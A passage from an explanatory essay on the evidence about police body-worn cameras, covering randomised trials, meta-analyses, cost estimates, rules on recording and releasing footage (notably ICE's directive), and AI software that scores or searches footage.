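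A trial that began in Las Vegas in 2014 randomised only volunteers, because the police union's contract prevented the department from making officers wear cameras. An earlier trial in Orlando also relied on volunteers. When Jefferys and colleagues pooled the two trials, force and complaints taken together were 31% lower for officers with cameras (interval 8% to 48%). In the ten studies of police reforms that officers could not refuse, the pooled fall was 8%, and the interval included zero. The fall may have been larger among volunteers because they follow the recording rules more faithfully. Jefferys and colleagues also suggest that officers in the early volunteer trials expected closer scrutiny than their supervisors could deliver, which would be consistent with a deterrent effect that fades as officers learn how rarely anyone watches. The difference between the two groups of studies was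 not statistically significant, so it may also be due to chance.

### Opposite results in Australia and Brazil

In a six-month trial in Western Australia, Clare, Henstock and colleagues (2019) randomised the shifts of 498 officers so that each officer served as their own comparison. According to CrimeSolutions, officers used force at a higher rate on camera days, while assaults on officers did not differ significantly. The site's index of camera programmes, *Body-worn Cameras*, rates the trial "Negative Effects" for both force and complaints. It also rates the cameras as effective at increasing field interviews, in which officers stop and question people. Questioning more people creates more occasions for force and complaints, so some of the harm may come from this extra activity. Fuller reporting of force on recorded days may also explain part of the increase.

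The strongest favourable trial comes from the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina. In *De-escalation technology*, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) randomised 450 officers in five precincts between September and December 2018. They also barred cameras on some days to test whether officers had learned lasting habits. The 150 officers with cameras had to keep them on for the whole shift and tell people they were being filmed. Episodes in which the police escalated, a measure that includes handcuffing as well as force, fell by about 61.2%, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Body Cameras Installation Program in Santa Catarina (Brazil)*.

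The unit of analysis may explain some of the gap between this trial and the others. Barbosa and colleagues analysed each dispatch, meaning each event to which police were sent, instead of each officer's total for the year. If two officers attend a fight and only one has a camera, an analysis by officer counts the fight partly as unrecorded, whereas an analysis by dispatch can count it as recorded. When Barbosa and colleagues applied the coarser methods of earlier trials to their own data, the estimated effect shrank, which is direct evidence that those methods can underestimate the effect of cameras. It does not show that this problem accounts for the null result in Washington, where officers worked under different rules and had a different starting level of force.

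In Santa Catarina, body cameras had larger effects where officers commonly used more force and when the officer wearing the camera was junior, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The camera as witness*. The larger effect on junior officers suggests deterrence more than self-awareness, because they have careers to protect, while self-awareness should affect a sergeant as much as a recruit.

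São Paulo is a later and much larger case, though not a randomised one. Its police introduced cameras unit by unit in 2022, and *Body Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) used the staggered timing to estimate that the cameras cut police killings by 51.8%. The whole decline came from fewer killings of Black people, whose death rate had been disproportionately high and afterwards matched that of white people. The effect was concentrated in poor neighbourhoods with high levels of police violence. Cameras can prevent more misconduct in a department that kills many people than in one where force is already rare and mostly lawful, so American departments should not expect the same percentage. Killings are also harder to leave out of the records than shoves, so changes in reporting are less likely to distort this result.

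### What the trials show when researchers pool them

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known one for cameras. It draws 116 effects on 12 kinds of outcome from 30 studies, most of them American and some without randomisation. Williams and colleagues later added the New York trial and a study by Taeho Kim, who compared American departments that had adopted cameras at different times.

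Jefferys and colleagues pooled studies of every kind of police reform and left out work from other countries. The table gives the pooled changes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Review | Studies | Use of force | Complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lum and colleagues | 30 on cameras | −6.8% (−19.5 to +7.9) | −16.6% (−30.0 to −0.7) |
| Williams and colleagues | The same 30, plus New York and Kim | −9.6% (−21.3 to +3.8) | −16.9% (−28.2 to −3.8) |
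| Jefferys and colleagues | 18 on all reforms, 10 of them on cameras | −11% (−25 to +5) | −18% (−39 to +12) |

The rows are less independent than they look, because all three reviews include many of the same trials. The estimates for complaints cluster around a fall of a sixth, and the interval excludes zero in the two reviews that cover only cameras, though narrowly in Lum and colleagues' review. The estimates for force all point to a modest fall, but every interval includes zero. Williams and colleagues report a p-value of 0.152 for force, which is the chance of seeing an estimate at least this large if cameras had no effect. In one passage they misread it as a one-in-seven chance that cameras have no effect, but that probability also depends on how plausible an effect was to begin with.

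Much of the evidence that cameras reduce force comes from Kim's study. Across 2,380 American departments, killings by police fell by 41% after departments adopted cameras, though the interval runs from 2% to 76%. In New Jersey, where the data are more detailed, all recorded force fell by 20% and force that caused injury fell by 42%. Kim looked at injuries separately because officers are less able to leave them unreported. This design handles small numbers and spillover between officers better than a trial does, but its results could be wrong if something else changed in the adopting departments when the cameras arrived. Kim reduced that risk by using the delay between a department's decision to buy cameras and the day officers began to wear them.

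### Why the average says little about the next department

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect. A police chief deciding whether to buy cameras needs to know what will happen in one department, which may differ from the average. A prediction interval gives the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. It adds the variation between places to the uncertainty about the average:

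prediction interval ≈ average effect ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. Meta-analysts usually work with logarithms so that a halving and a doubling count as equally large. In the review by Jefferys and colleagues, the average logged effect on force is −0.12, SE is 0.08 and τ is about 0.15. The square root in the formula is then 0.17, about twice the standard error alone. The formula gives an interval of −36% to +24%, close to the published −35% to +22%. For complaints, the published prediction interval is −43% to +22%.

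If the true effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread, about one reform in five would increase force. More studies would narrow the confidence interval by estimating the average more precisely. But the prediction interval would stay wide because effects vary between places, at least until researchers learned why cameras work in some departments and fail in others. These figures cover training and other reforms as well as cameras, so they are only a rough guide to cameras alone.

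### Whether cameras are worth their cost

Williams and colleagues estimated that cameras return $4.95 in benefits for each dollar spent. Most of the benefit comes from fewer non-fatal uses of force. New Jersey's data imply 144 of these a year per 100,000 residents. They assumed that cameras prevent 9.6% of them and valued each prevented incident at $109,000, an estimate of what people would pay to prevent an aggravated assault. That gives about $1.5 million. Fewer killings add about $0.3 million and fewer complaints about $0.13 million, for a total of $1.94 million against costs of $392,700.

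More than three-quarters of the estimated benefit therefore depends on a reduction in force that is statistically indistinguishable from zero in the pooled trials. The estimate also values every avoided use of force as if it were an aggravated assault, though many departments count handcuffing as force. If the calculation included only the 30 incidents per 100,000 residents that cause injury, the benefit-cost ratio would fall to about 1.9. If cameras did not reduce force, the savings from fewer complaints would cover only about a third of the cost. The study's range for the ratio is 0.95 to 26.51.

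They argue that a city should not wait for statistical significance before acting, because refusing a useful reform is also a mistake. That is reasonable as long as the best estimate is unbiased. They acknowledge that departments willing to host a trial may be the ones keenest to make cameras work, which could bias the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any loss of privacy for the people recorded, so it cannot settle the fifth premise, on whether recording gives the police more power over the public than it takes away.

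### What a fall in complaints means

Cameras have their best record on complaints, but complaints are also the hardest outcome to interpret. Ariel and colleagues noted in the Rialto paper that investigators frequently uphold 10% of complaints or fewer. A low number of complaints may mean that officers behave well, or that people see no point in complaining. Lum and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows why complaints fall when officers wear cameras, though there are four main explanations.

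Officers may behave better when they wear cameras. The Brazilian studies support this, because they measured police conduct without relying on complaints. Barbosa and colleagues tested several mechanisms in Santa Catarina and found the results consistent with a change in police behavior. In São Paulo, Fagundes and colleagues found no evidence that citizens' behavior had changed. In New York, complaints fell but recorded force did not. But people also complain about rudeness and unfair treatment, so officers there may have become more polite without using less force.

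Members of the public may behave better when they notice a camera, which gives officers fewer confrontations to mishandle. But Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most people could not remember whether the officer had worn one. People may respond differently when an officer announces the recording, as the Rialto protocol required. In most trials, researchers cannot tell whether officers or the public calmed down first, because the force and complaint figures would look the same either way.

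People may also make fewer false complaints when they know a recording exists, and many officers like cameras for this reason. Fewer false complaints would protect innocent officers and save investigators' time, but would not mean that the cameras had restrained officers.

Finally, people with real grievances may keep quiet. Someone who was drunk or shouting during an arrest may not want the department to replay the footage, even if the officer then hit them. But Williams and colleagues point out that cameras could also encourage complaints, because people who once expected the officer's word to be believed over theirs might now come forward with video to support them. If so, conduct improved by more than the fall in complaints suggests.

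The share of complaints upheld could help show why complaints fall after officers start wearing cameras. Suppose a department had been receiving 100 complaints and upholding 10. If cameras deter 20 false complaints, it upholds 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. If officers behave better and every kind of complaint falls by a fifth, it upholds 8 out of 80, still 10%. If the 20 missing complaints are mostly genuine ones from people too frightened to file them, both the number upheld and the share fall. Video also makes genuine complaints easier to prove, which would raise the share in all three cases, so researchers would also need to know how often investigators had usable evidence.

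Few studies collected the data for even this rough test. Jefferys and colleagues found that only some studies separated complaints into those filed, dismissed and upheld. The seven-site study had no data on the type of complaint, although it mentions another of Ariel's trials, in which complaints about force fell and complaints about other misconduct rose.

Cameras could weaken deterrence if they discourage genuine complaints. Departments often review footage because someone has complained, so with fewer complaints they would have less reason to watch the recordings. The chance of a sanction could then fall even though departments have more evidence than before.

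### Whether officers did less when recorded

On average, the trials show no clear drop in police activity, although critics feared that officers would avoid unnecessary encounters once each one might end up in a disciplinary file. In Lum and colleagues' review, officers' self-initiated work rose by 3.8% (interval from −5.2% to +13.5%) and arrests fell by 3.9% (interval from −12.7% to +5.8%). CrimeSolutions, which breaks the same review down by outcome, lists no significant effect on traffic stops or field interviews. Only five studies measured each of those outcomes, and eight measured self-initiated work, so the evidence against a general collapse in police activity is stronger than the evidence against small or local declines.

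Kim found no significant change in arrests or crime, and in São Paulo the large fall in killings came without any sign that officers were working less. Fetzer, Souza and colleagues did find fewer arrests in Santa Catarina, in their team's earlier paper *De-escalation technology*, but they also found that officers recorded more crime and that the effects were strongest in less serious events. Officers avoiding work would be unlikely to record more crime, so they seem to have been settling minor incidents without handcuffs.

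Cameras might instead make officers enforce the law more strictly, because an officer who lets someone off with an informal warning now leaves a video of the offence and of the decision to ignore it. Lum and colleagues found no consistent increase in arrests, but in New York reported stops rose by 38.8% in the camera precincts. The people stopped were more likely to be non-white than those stopped by officers without cameras. The stops also led to fewer summonses, and reviewers more often judged them illegal.

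New York's officers may have made more stops, or they may have made the same number and reported more of them because a video could reveal an omission. Williams and colleagues mention both explanations without choosing between them. A rise in illegal stops fits the second explanation well, since officers have the most reason not to report a stop they cannot justify. In that case, the cameras exposed unlawful stops that had previously gone uncounted. If officers did stop more people, residents of the camera precincts faced more police intrusion while the city's complaint figures improved.

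## Who controls the recording

The first two premises require a record of what officers do and a way for outsiders to get it. With body cameras, the police usually control both. An officer decides when to start recording, and the department stores the file, edits it and decides whether anyone else may see it. Researchers who ran the trials wrote a protocol on when cameras had to be on, instead of leaving that decision to officers, but police forces followed it to very different degrees.

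### Discretion over the record button

Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, used differences in compliance with the recording protocol to explain why use of force had fallen at some of their ten sites and risen at others. The protocol, which followed Rialto's, required officers to record every encounter on camera shifts, starting as soon as they left the car, and to carry no camera on comparison shifts. The researchers judged compliance from police forces' reports, daily logs and camera data. Even one minute of footage on a comparison shift counted as a breach, as did a camera shift with no footage.

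| What officers did | Sites | Frontline officers | Force on camera shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the protocol on both kinds of shift | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
| Followed it on comparison shifts, but chose when to record on camera shifts | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
| Chose when to record on both kinds of shift | 4 | 1,647 | No difference |

The gap between the first two groups is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The result in the last row is weak evidence about the effect of cameras, because the two kinds of shift hardly differed at those sites. But those sites carry nearly two-thirds of the weight in the ten-site average, which helps explain why that average was close to zero.

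It is less certain that discretion caused the gap. The researchers randomly assigned cameras to shifts, but they did not randomly assign which sites followed the protocol. They had planned to analyse discretion, but could sort the sites only after seeing what officers did. A force whose officers obey a recording rule may also have stricter supervisors, who might be the reason cameras work there. The group that followed the protocol is also small. Two of its three sites had 23 and 22 officers and seem to belong to the same force, since the paper lists the same population and number of shifts for both. The third site, with 115 officers, made four-fifths of the group's arrests.

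The rise in force is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that officers tend to switch the camera on when an encounter is already escalating, and that switching it on in the middle of an argument can make the other person angrier. Only the second explanation could account for more force on camera shifts, because the trials counted force whether or not a camera recorded it.

The apparent rise may also come from how the researchers measured force. They counted force per arrest, so the rate rises if officers with cameras make fewer arrests and use the same amount of force. Ten incidents in 100 arrests is a rate of 10%, and ten in 80 is 12.5%. An experiment in Mesa, Arizona, which the paper cites, found that officers without cameras were more likely to make arrests. But fewer arrests would not explain why the rate fell at the sites that followed the protocol.

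Lum and colleagues' review of 30 studies reached the similar but more tentative conclusion that restricting officers' discretion over the camera "may reduce police use of force", according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary. One reason for caution is that the review includes trials by Ariel's group, so it is partly the same evidence. Another is that Lum, in *The Impact of Body-Worn Cameras on Officer and Citizen Behaviors*, lists discretion as one of eight features the team tested as possible explanations for the varying results. Even if none of the eight mattered, independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result.

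### São Paulo's continuous recording

The military police of São Paulo, who patrol the state's streets, gave officers little choice over what was recorded. Their cameras recorded the whole shift, and officers had no button to prevent it. By default, the video was low resolution and had no sound. When an officer pressed the button at the start of an incident, the camera added sound and a sharper picture.

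Fagundes and colleagues estimated that these cameras reduced police killings, and officers in the Santa Catarina trial also had to record for the whole shift. Two of the most favourable results for body cameras therefore come from forces that gave officers little discretion over recording. But neither study compared continuous recording with officer-triggered recording, so discretion may not explain the difference from American results.

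In May 2024 the state government sought bids for 12,000 new cameras that would record only after an officer or a control room had started them. The government cited battery life and the cost of storage. That December the president of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ordered the force to keep recording continuously for the time being. A settlement in 2025 let the state bring in the new cameras, with remote and automatic triggers in case officers don't press the button.

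Killings by the state's police had already risen sharply in 2023 and 2024, while the older cameras were still in use, which suggests that continuous recording is not enough. A new state government had taken office in January 2023 with a harder line on crime, and officers may have concluded that their superiors would no longer use the footage against them.

### Rules on when to record

Most American police still start their cameras by pressing a button, partly because many models' batteries cannot last through a ten-hour shift of continuous recording, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Why ICE's body camera policies make the videos unlikely to improve accountability*. ICE's February directive (ICE, 2025) is a useful example of a camera policy because it covers every stage from starting a recording to releasing it to the public.

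ICE's directive requires officers to start recording at the beginning of an arrest, search, frisk or other enforcement activity, or as soon as they safely can. They may stop when a supervisor or team leader judges the scene secure. An officer who fails to record must explain why in writing, but the directive sets no penalty. Its exceptions include undercover work, healthcare facilities, and interviews inside jails and detention centres. The healthcare exception protects patients' privacy, but the exception for jails and detention centres means interviews can go unrecorded where the person being questioned cannot leave and no bystander can film.

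A rule of this kind still depends on the officer to use the camera. On 20 September 2026 an ICE recruit in Austin, Texas, shot a Venezuelan man without using an agency-issued camera, according to a Washington Post report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues directive on body-worn cameras for enforcement activities*. DHS said the shooting resulted from a dangerous attempt to evade arrest. ICE then emailed its officers a reminder to switch their cameras on. Bitonel (2026) reported in *Austin ICE shooting* that the city's police, who had responded to the shooting, released their own body camera footage and a phone video two days later.

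### Watching the video before giving a statement

An ICE directive lets officers watch their own footage before they write a report, before they give a required statement about their use of force, and when they are the subject of a complaint. If they watch it before writing a report, the report must state that they did. The directive does not give the person they arrested the same right.

The main argument for letting officers watch the video before giving their account is that people remember violent events badly, and an honest officer who gets the order of events wrong can look like a liar. The main argument against it is that an officer who has seen the video can fit the account to it. American courts judge force largely by how the situation would have appeared to a reasonable officer at the scene, so what the officer saw and feared is important evidence that a camera cannot record. Once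 the officer has watched the video, nobody can separate what the officer perceived at the time from what the officer learned afterwards.

The arrest of Luis Quintero-Andrade, a restaurant worker in West Chester, Pennsylvania, shows why it can be valuable for an officer's account to differ from the video. Two ICE officers arrested him without a warrant on 18 October 2026 as he walked to work. Their report claimed that he matched the description of another target, refused to cooperate and carried a fake green card and Social Security card. The body camera footage showed officers grabbing him about 24 seconds into the encounter and never checking his identification. Hampton (2026), in *ICE story blown apart by bodycams*, reports that Judge Mary Kay Costello ordered ICE to free him, finding that the officers had no basis for the arrest. The video was enough to show this, but the mismatch also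 showed that the report was unreliable. The judge could not have discovered that if the officers had written the report to fit the video.

A department can get most of the benefit of both approaches by having officers give an account before watching the footage and add corrections afterward, and by keeping both versions. An honest officer can then fix mistakes, and an investigator can see what changed. ICE's disclosure rule is weaker because readers learn that the account may not be independent but don't get one given before the officer watched the footage.

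### Storing the footage

ICE officers must upload footage within 24 hours and label it within 72 hours of the upload. After a death, a serious injury or any use of force that officers have to report, a supervisor takes the camera and uploads the recording instead. The storage system must log everyone who opens a file and their reason, and staff may not delete or alter recordings except where the directive allows it. ICE keeps all its footage until the National Archives approves a schedule for disposing of it.

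Indefinite storage helps people who complain late, but it can also expose everyone else on the recordings to face recognition. ICE bans face recognition on live body camera video but permits searches that use still images from stored footage, so the longer it keeps the files, the more faces it can search.

Outsiders can't use stored footage if they don't know it exists. In Quintero-Andrade's case, the government first told the court that ICE had no footage of the arrest, although the arrest report mentioned it. Hours later, the government said the footage did exist. ICE requires officers to note in their reports whether they made a recording, so the court could find evidence of the footage there. Someone whom officers push to the ground and then let go may have no report to consult.

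### Redaction

Before ICE releases footage to the public, its privacy office must hide victims' identities, other protected personal information, details of sensitive police methods and the faces of ICE's own officers. The directive also allows staff to remove other details, including name tags and badge numbers. The original stays intact, and different rules apply to footage that ICE hands over in a lawsuit.

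Hiding a victim's face protects someone who did not choose to be filmed and usually removes little that a viewer needs to judge the officer. Hiding the officer's identity makes it harder for citizens to pool what they know, which Brin proposed they do. A civil-liberties group with forty redacted videos, for example, cannot tell whether the same officer appears in more than one. An agency worried about threats to its staff could give each officer a fixed code, so that viewers could link videos of the same officer without learning the officer's name.

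### Public release

ICE's directive has a faster process for releasing footage of a serious injury or a death in custody. A committee of nine ICE officials and agency lawyers reviews the footage, and the deputy director makes a recommendation to the director. ICE releases the video, ideally within 72 hours, if it decides release is in "the best interests of the agency". Even then, the director may block or indefinitely delay the release for "specific and compelling circumstances" that redaction cannot resolve.

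Many agencies release footage selectively, but ICE's written rules are unusually open about it, according to Christopher Schneider, a Canadian sociologist who studies body cameras. He told the Associated Press, in *ICE will release body camera video only when seen in the agency's* (2026), that ICE was in some ways "saying the quiet part out loud". David Venturella, ICE's acting director, replied that the report had confused the fast route for releasing footage with the agency's wider power to release it, according to ABC News' *ICE says it expects to equip every field officer with body cameras* (2026). He said the restrictions protect investigations and privacy. Venturella is right that people can also seek footage through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. But those routes are slow, and a lawsuit usually needs a lawyer, while the agency can publish its account of a shooting the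 same day.

Selective release can mislead the public even if every published video is genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department records 100 serious incidents and officers acted wrongly in 20 of them. If it publishes 2 of those 20 videos and 60 of the other 80, viewers see misconduct in about 3% of the published videos, although it occurred in 20% of the recorded incidents.

Cities vary widely in how they release police footage. The Associated Press reported that a police watchdog agency in Chicago routinely publishes footage of shootings and other serious uses of force within 60 days, while Philadelphia's police very rarely release video of particular incidents and have no policy on when to do so. National figures are rare, but a 2023 ProPublica investigation by Eric Umansky identified 79 killings by American police in June 2022 that body cameras had captured. More than a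 year later, the authorities or the victims' families had released footage of only 33. Police killings attract more press attention and lawsuits than other uses of force, so the share released is probably lower for lesser incidents.

### Federal immigration agents in 2026

ICE's use of body cameras has depended on presidential orders and money. Congress told the agency in 2021 to design a pilot programme, and President Biden ordered federal officers to wear cameras in 2022. President Trump rescinded that order on returning to office, according to NPR's *ICE says it has enough body cameras now*. A month into the new term, ICE issued its own directive, which applied only where it had already introduced cameras and made expansion depend on funding. The administration later tried to cut the camera programme as arrests rose, according to Reader Supported News' *As ICE Arrests Surged, Trump Administration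 Sought to Cut Bodycam Program*.

In January 2026 federal immigration officers shot and killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, promised to deploy body cameras "rapidly" as funding allowed (Alvarez, Lybrand and Levenson, 2026, *Lack of body cameras on ICE agents fuels more uncertainty*). In February Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, told a House committee that about 3,000 of the agency's roughly 13,000 agents wore one, Fox News reported.

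ICE spread those cameras unevenly, and some field offices had none. According to court records cited by NPR, the St. Paul office, which covers Minneapolis, was one of them during the winter operation there. If ICE had spread the cameras evenly, about two-thirds of four-person teams would have had at least one.

Congress gave ICE $20 million for cameras in a bill passed on 30 April, but lawmakers could not agree on whether to require the agency to buy or use them. In July ICE officers shot and killed Lorenzo Salgado Araujo in Houston and, days later, Johan Sebastián Durán Guerrero in Maine. Cameras recorded neither shooting. The day after the second shooting, ICE began buying equipment from the manufacturer Axon, and its spending reached $30.9 million.

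DHS then required at least one camera per arrest team, according to CBS News' *Every ICE arrest team will now have an agent with a body*. By September, ICE said it had enough cameras for all its officers. At the start of October, it was still training some officers and had missed its own deadline.

The agencies have been slower to release footage than to buy cameras. Lyons promised in February that footage from ICE's Minnesota operations would be released. By August, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had still not released its officers' video of Pretti's death. Its commissioner had told lawmakers that the agency would do so "when it's appropriate". NPR reports that the footage contradicted the administration's first account of the killing.

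Courts have pushed harder. Besides the class action in Oregon and the ruling for Quintero-Andrade, Hampton mentions an Oregon judge who found that an ICE officer had lied in an arrest report, and a Virginia judge who ordered the agency to produce its footage. These cases meet the second premise only for people who have a lawyer and whose cases reach a judge.

### Reasons for holding footage back

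Police have good reasons not to publish all footage immediately. Body cameras film people in their homes, victims of rape and domestic violence, children and informants. Early release can also damage an investigation or prosecution, because a witness who has seen the video may describe the video instead of the event, and jurors may form a view before the trial.

If watching the footage would spoil a bystander's account, it would also spoil the account of the officer who fired. A department that withholds video to protect an investigation undermines that protection by letting the officer under investigation watch it before giving a statement. ICE's directive allows the agency to withhold video from the public while letting the officer watch it first.

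Release rules can meet most of these concerns without leaving the choice to the department. Investigators need time to interview witnesses, and a deadline such as Chicago's 60 days gives them some. If they need more, they can request a fixed extension and publish the reason. Redaction solves many privacy problems, and where it can't, the victim or the family can have a say in whether the public sees the video. The victim or family can also watch it privately much earlier, with the same care to protect witness interviews. The second condition in ICE's directive is already a suitable test: whether a specific objection remains after redaction. If ICE removed the first condition, which concerns the agency's interests, the directive would start from a presumption of release.

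The rule also has to bind the agency. ICE may change its directive at any time without notice, and the directive's closing clause gives no one the right to enforce it in court. Congress could have attached release conditions to the $20 million.

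## Who reviews the footage, and what AI review changes

The third premise requires someone to examine the record, since a department could release every recording it made and still restrain nobody if no one watched. Cameras produce far more footage than people have time to see. *From Weapons to Events* reports that 814 officers in London's year-long trial made 48,281 recordings lasting 12,212 hours. That is only fifteen hours per officer, so they must have recorded a small part of their work, yet watching it all once would have taken seven or eight people a full working year. The Metropolitan Police then announced plans to buy about 20,000 cameras. At fifteen hours per camera, watching a year's footage would take nearly 190 people working full-time.

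### How much footage people watch

The usual American estimates are informed guesses. Chris Sansone, a former police lieutenant, writes in Police Magazine's *My Technology Can…Automate Body-Worn Camera Reviews* that agencies review less than 1% of their videos. Sansone works for Truleo, which sells software for reviewing footage, and gives no source for the figure. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University who has run trials of that software, says "often under 5%" in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*

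New York has firmer numbers because a federal court has overseen the city's stop-and-frisk practices since 2013. Mylan Denerstein, the court's independent monitor, sent the court a study of street stops by the linguist Rob Voigt and colleagues (Denerstein 2026, *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*). Officers recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023, and the monitor's team audits about 575 encounters a quarter. If each encounter has two videos, the team sees roughly one video in a thousand. Police supervisors and investigators watch others, usually because of a complaint or a serious incident.

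Who reviews the stops also matters. In the second quarter of 2025, New York's sergeants and lieutenants checked stop reports and judged 2% of stops, 4% of frisks and 4% of searches unlawful. For a sample from the same quarter, the monitor's team put the figures at 9%, 21% and 23%. The gap was wider in 2022 for the Neighborhood Safety Teams, specialised units that stop people on their own initiative. Supervisors approved every stop they reviewed, but the monitor found only 63% lawful. Some of the difference may come from the material, since a stop report is the officer's own account and the monitor's team also watches video. Some may also come from the reviewers' positions, since sergeants have to work with the officers they review and the monitor answers to a judge.

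### How Truleo turns a recording into a score

Officers upload their footage as usual, and the department's evidence system passes it to Truleo's servers, where software transcribes the audio. Language models then pick out passages in which, for example, the officer makes an arrest, swears or explains a decision. Truleo gives each file a risk score based on signs of detentions, arrests, force, pursuits and profanity, and shows supervisors the riskiest files first. It also rates the officer's professionalism, giving higher ratings when the officer shows empathy, thanks people, calls them "sir" or "ma'am", asks questions or explains things.

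Supervisors choose which behaviours the software flags, including interrupting people and muting the camera (Undark, 2024). An officer who stays polite when someone refuses an order gets an email of praise, copied to the sergeant. An officer who uses slurs, insults or threats is reported to a superior within hours (Axios, *New AI tool instantly analyzes police bodycam footage*, 2023). Alameda, California, pays $36,000 a year for the service, and larger departments pay more.

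A transcript leaves out anything silent. An officer who shouts orders during a struggle will probably trigger a flag, but one who silently twists a handcuffed man's arm may not. The transcript can also be wrong. Voigt's team found about 31 errors per 100 words in the automatic transcripts that Axon, the camera manufacturer, supplied for New York's footage. The software did even worse at identifying who was speaking. Truleo's transcripts may be better, but they come from the same kind of recording, with traffic, radios and several people talking at once. If the software attributes a driver's swearing to the officer, it lowers the officer's score for keeping calm.

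Truleo can also filter out what civilians say, which the company advertises as a privacy feature in *Automated Body Camera Review Platform Empowers Police to Optimize Officer Training*. The filter protects people who never agreed to be recorded, but it also removes their objections. Voigt's team found that civilians pushed back more often in stops that officers had failed to report, so a department that used the filter would lose one of the better signs that an encounter had gone wrong.

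### The randomised trials of Truleo

Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led the first trials, at the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. Aurora was under a consent decree, a court-enforced reform agreement, while Richland County had no outside oversight of this kind. The researchers registered their plans in advance and randomly chose which officers the software would audit. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that substandard conduct fell significantly in Aurora and that officers in Richland County had more highly professional encounters.

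An executive summary circulated in 2024 gave the sizes of these effects. In Aurora, where 220 officers took part, profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57%, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. In Richland County, where 180 deputies took part, professional behaviour rose by 82%, according to Truleo's press release *Study*. These relative changes are hard to interpret without a starting level. A 57% fall could mean a drop from 100 instances per thousand encounters to 43, or from ten to about four.

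Adams takes the two results to suggest that AI review reduces bad encounters in a troubled agency and increases good ones in a stable agency. That is plausible, since an agency with few bad encounters has little room to reduce them. But the two agencies differ in many other ways, and the evidence would be stronger if the same measure had improved in both.

White's team ran a similar trial in two small Arizona departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, with just under 100 officers between them. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* compared officers who had Truleo for six months with officers who did not. Officers with the software received more ratings of high professionalism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that combined the departments, though the combined result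 depended on whether the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

That correction matters because the trial measured at least six outcomes in each department, and twelve independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance 46% of the time. The fall in force is therefore a reason to run a larger trial. White's team has also been studying the software at the Arizona Department of Public Safety, a large state agency. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the Arizona research, has also given money to Truleo.

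Even a larger trial would not solve another problem, which is that Truleo both delivered the treatment and measured professionalism in all these trials. Only officers with the software learn which words raise their scores, so if their scores rise, they may be treating people better or may only have learned the scoring rules. They could also improve their scores by muting the microphone before swearing, since the software can flag the muting but cannot score unrecorded speech. Counts of force and complaints avoid this problem because they don't come from Truleo, though they depend on the department's own reporting.

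### Comparing the scores with human judgement

The rival product TrustStat, made by Polis Solutions, analyses video as well as speech. *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026), a project in which the company took part, compared TrustStat's ratings with those of 66 people: community members, police supervisors, and university staff and students. The software's median rating was 89.5, while the three groups' medians ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But everyone rated the same ten videos, which the researchers had picked by hand, and the scores were so high and so close together that even a poor instrument might look accurate.

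*Artificial intelligence in police research* reports an independent test that was less favorable to TrustStat. The research team ran it on videos that human coders had already coded for the team's evaluation of a de-escalation course for police in Virginia Beach. Officers who kept repeating commands got lower ratings for respect, with a correlation of −0.38, so one measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. Correlations with empathy were about 0.2. Human coders found that trained officers started more personal conversations and repeated commands less often, but TrustStat detected neither difference. It rated trained officers as more respectful, calmer and better in tone, which the human coders had not measured.

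Polis Solutions had also designed the course, so its software was evaluating the company's own training. When the researchers asked how the software produced its scores, the company refused to say, citing trade secrets. Secrecy makes a score harder for officers to game, but it also prevents a department that buys such a product, or an officer who disputes a low rating, from finding out what the score rewards.

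### Finding unreported stops in New York

Voigt's team instead used language software to find encounters that a human should watch. Under New York law, officers may approach and question people who remain free to leave, but they need reasonable suspicion to detain someone, and they must report each detention as a stop. In 2024 the monitor's team found that officers had not properly documented about 41% of the stops it audited, and in the second quarter of 2025 the share was 27%. Officers label their own videos, so a stop labelled as a casual conversation is hidden among millions of real conversations.

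The researchers trained their models on transcripts of 2,858 encounters that retired judges or the monitor's experts had classified. The software learned which words and phrases went with detention, without preset rules. In tests where guessing would be right half the time, it separated properly documented stops from casual encounters with 91% accuracy, but accuracy was 72.9% for stops that officers had failed to report. Officers who document a stop more often mention "the reason" for it and say whether the person is free to go, which makes those stops easier to recognise.

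Even the lower accuracy can save a reviewer a lot of time. The monitor's team watched 1,156 encounters that officers had labelled as low-level and found that 18.7%, or about 216, were stops. When the researchers ranked all 1,156 by the model's estimate, 36.3% of the top 300, or about 109, were stops, according to *AI for Research*, the team's summary of its methods. A reviewer watching 300 at random would have found about 56. With the ranking, a reviewer can therefore find about half of the unreported stops in about a quarter of the viewing time. But a monitor who watched only those 300 would miss the other half, which make up about one in eight of the remaining 856 encounters.

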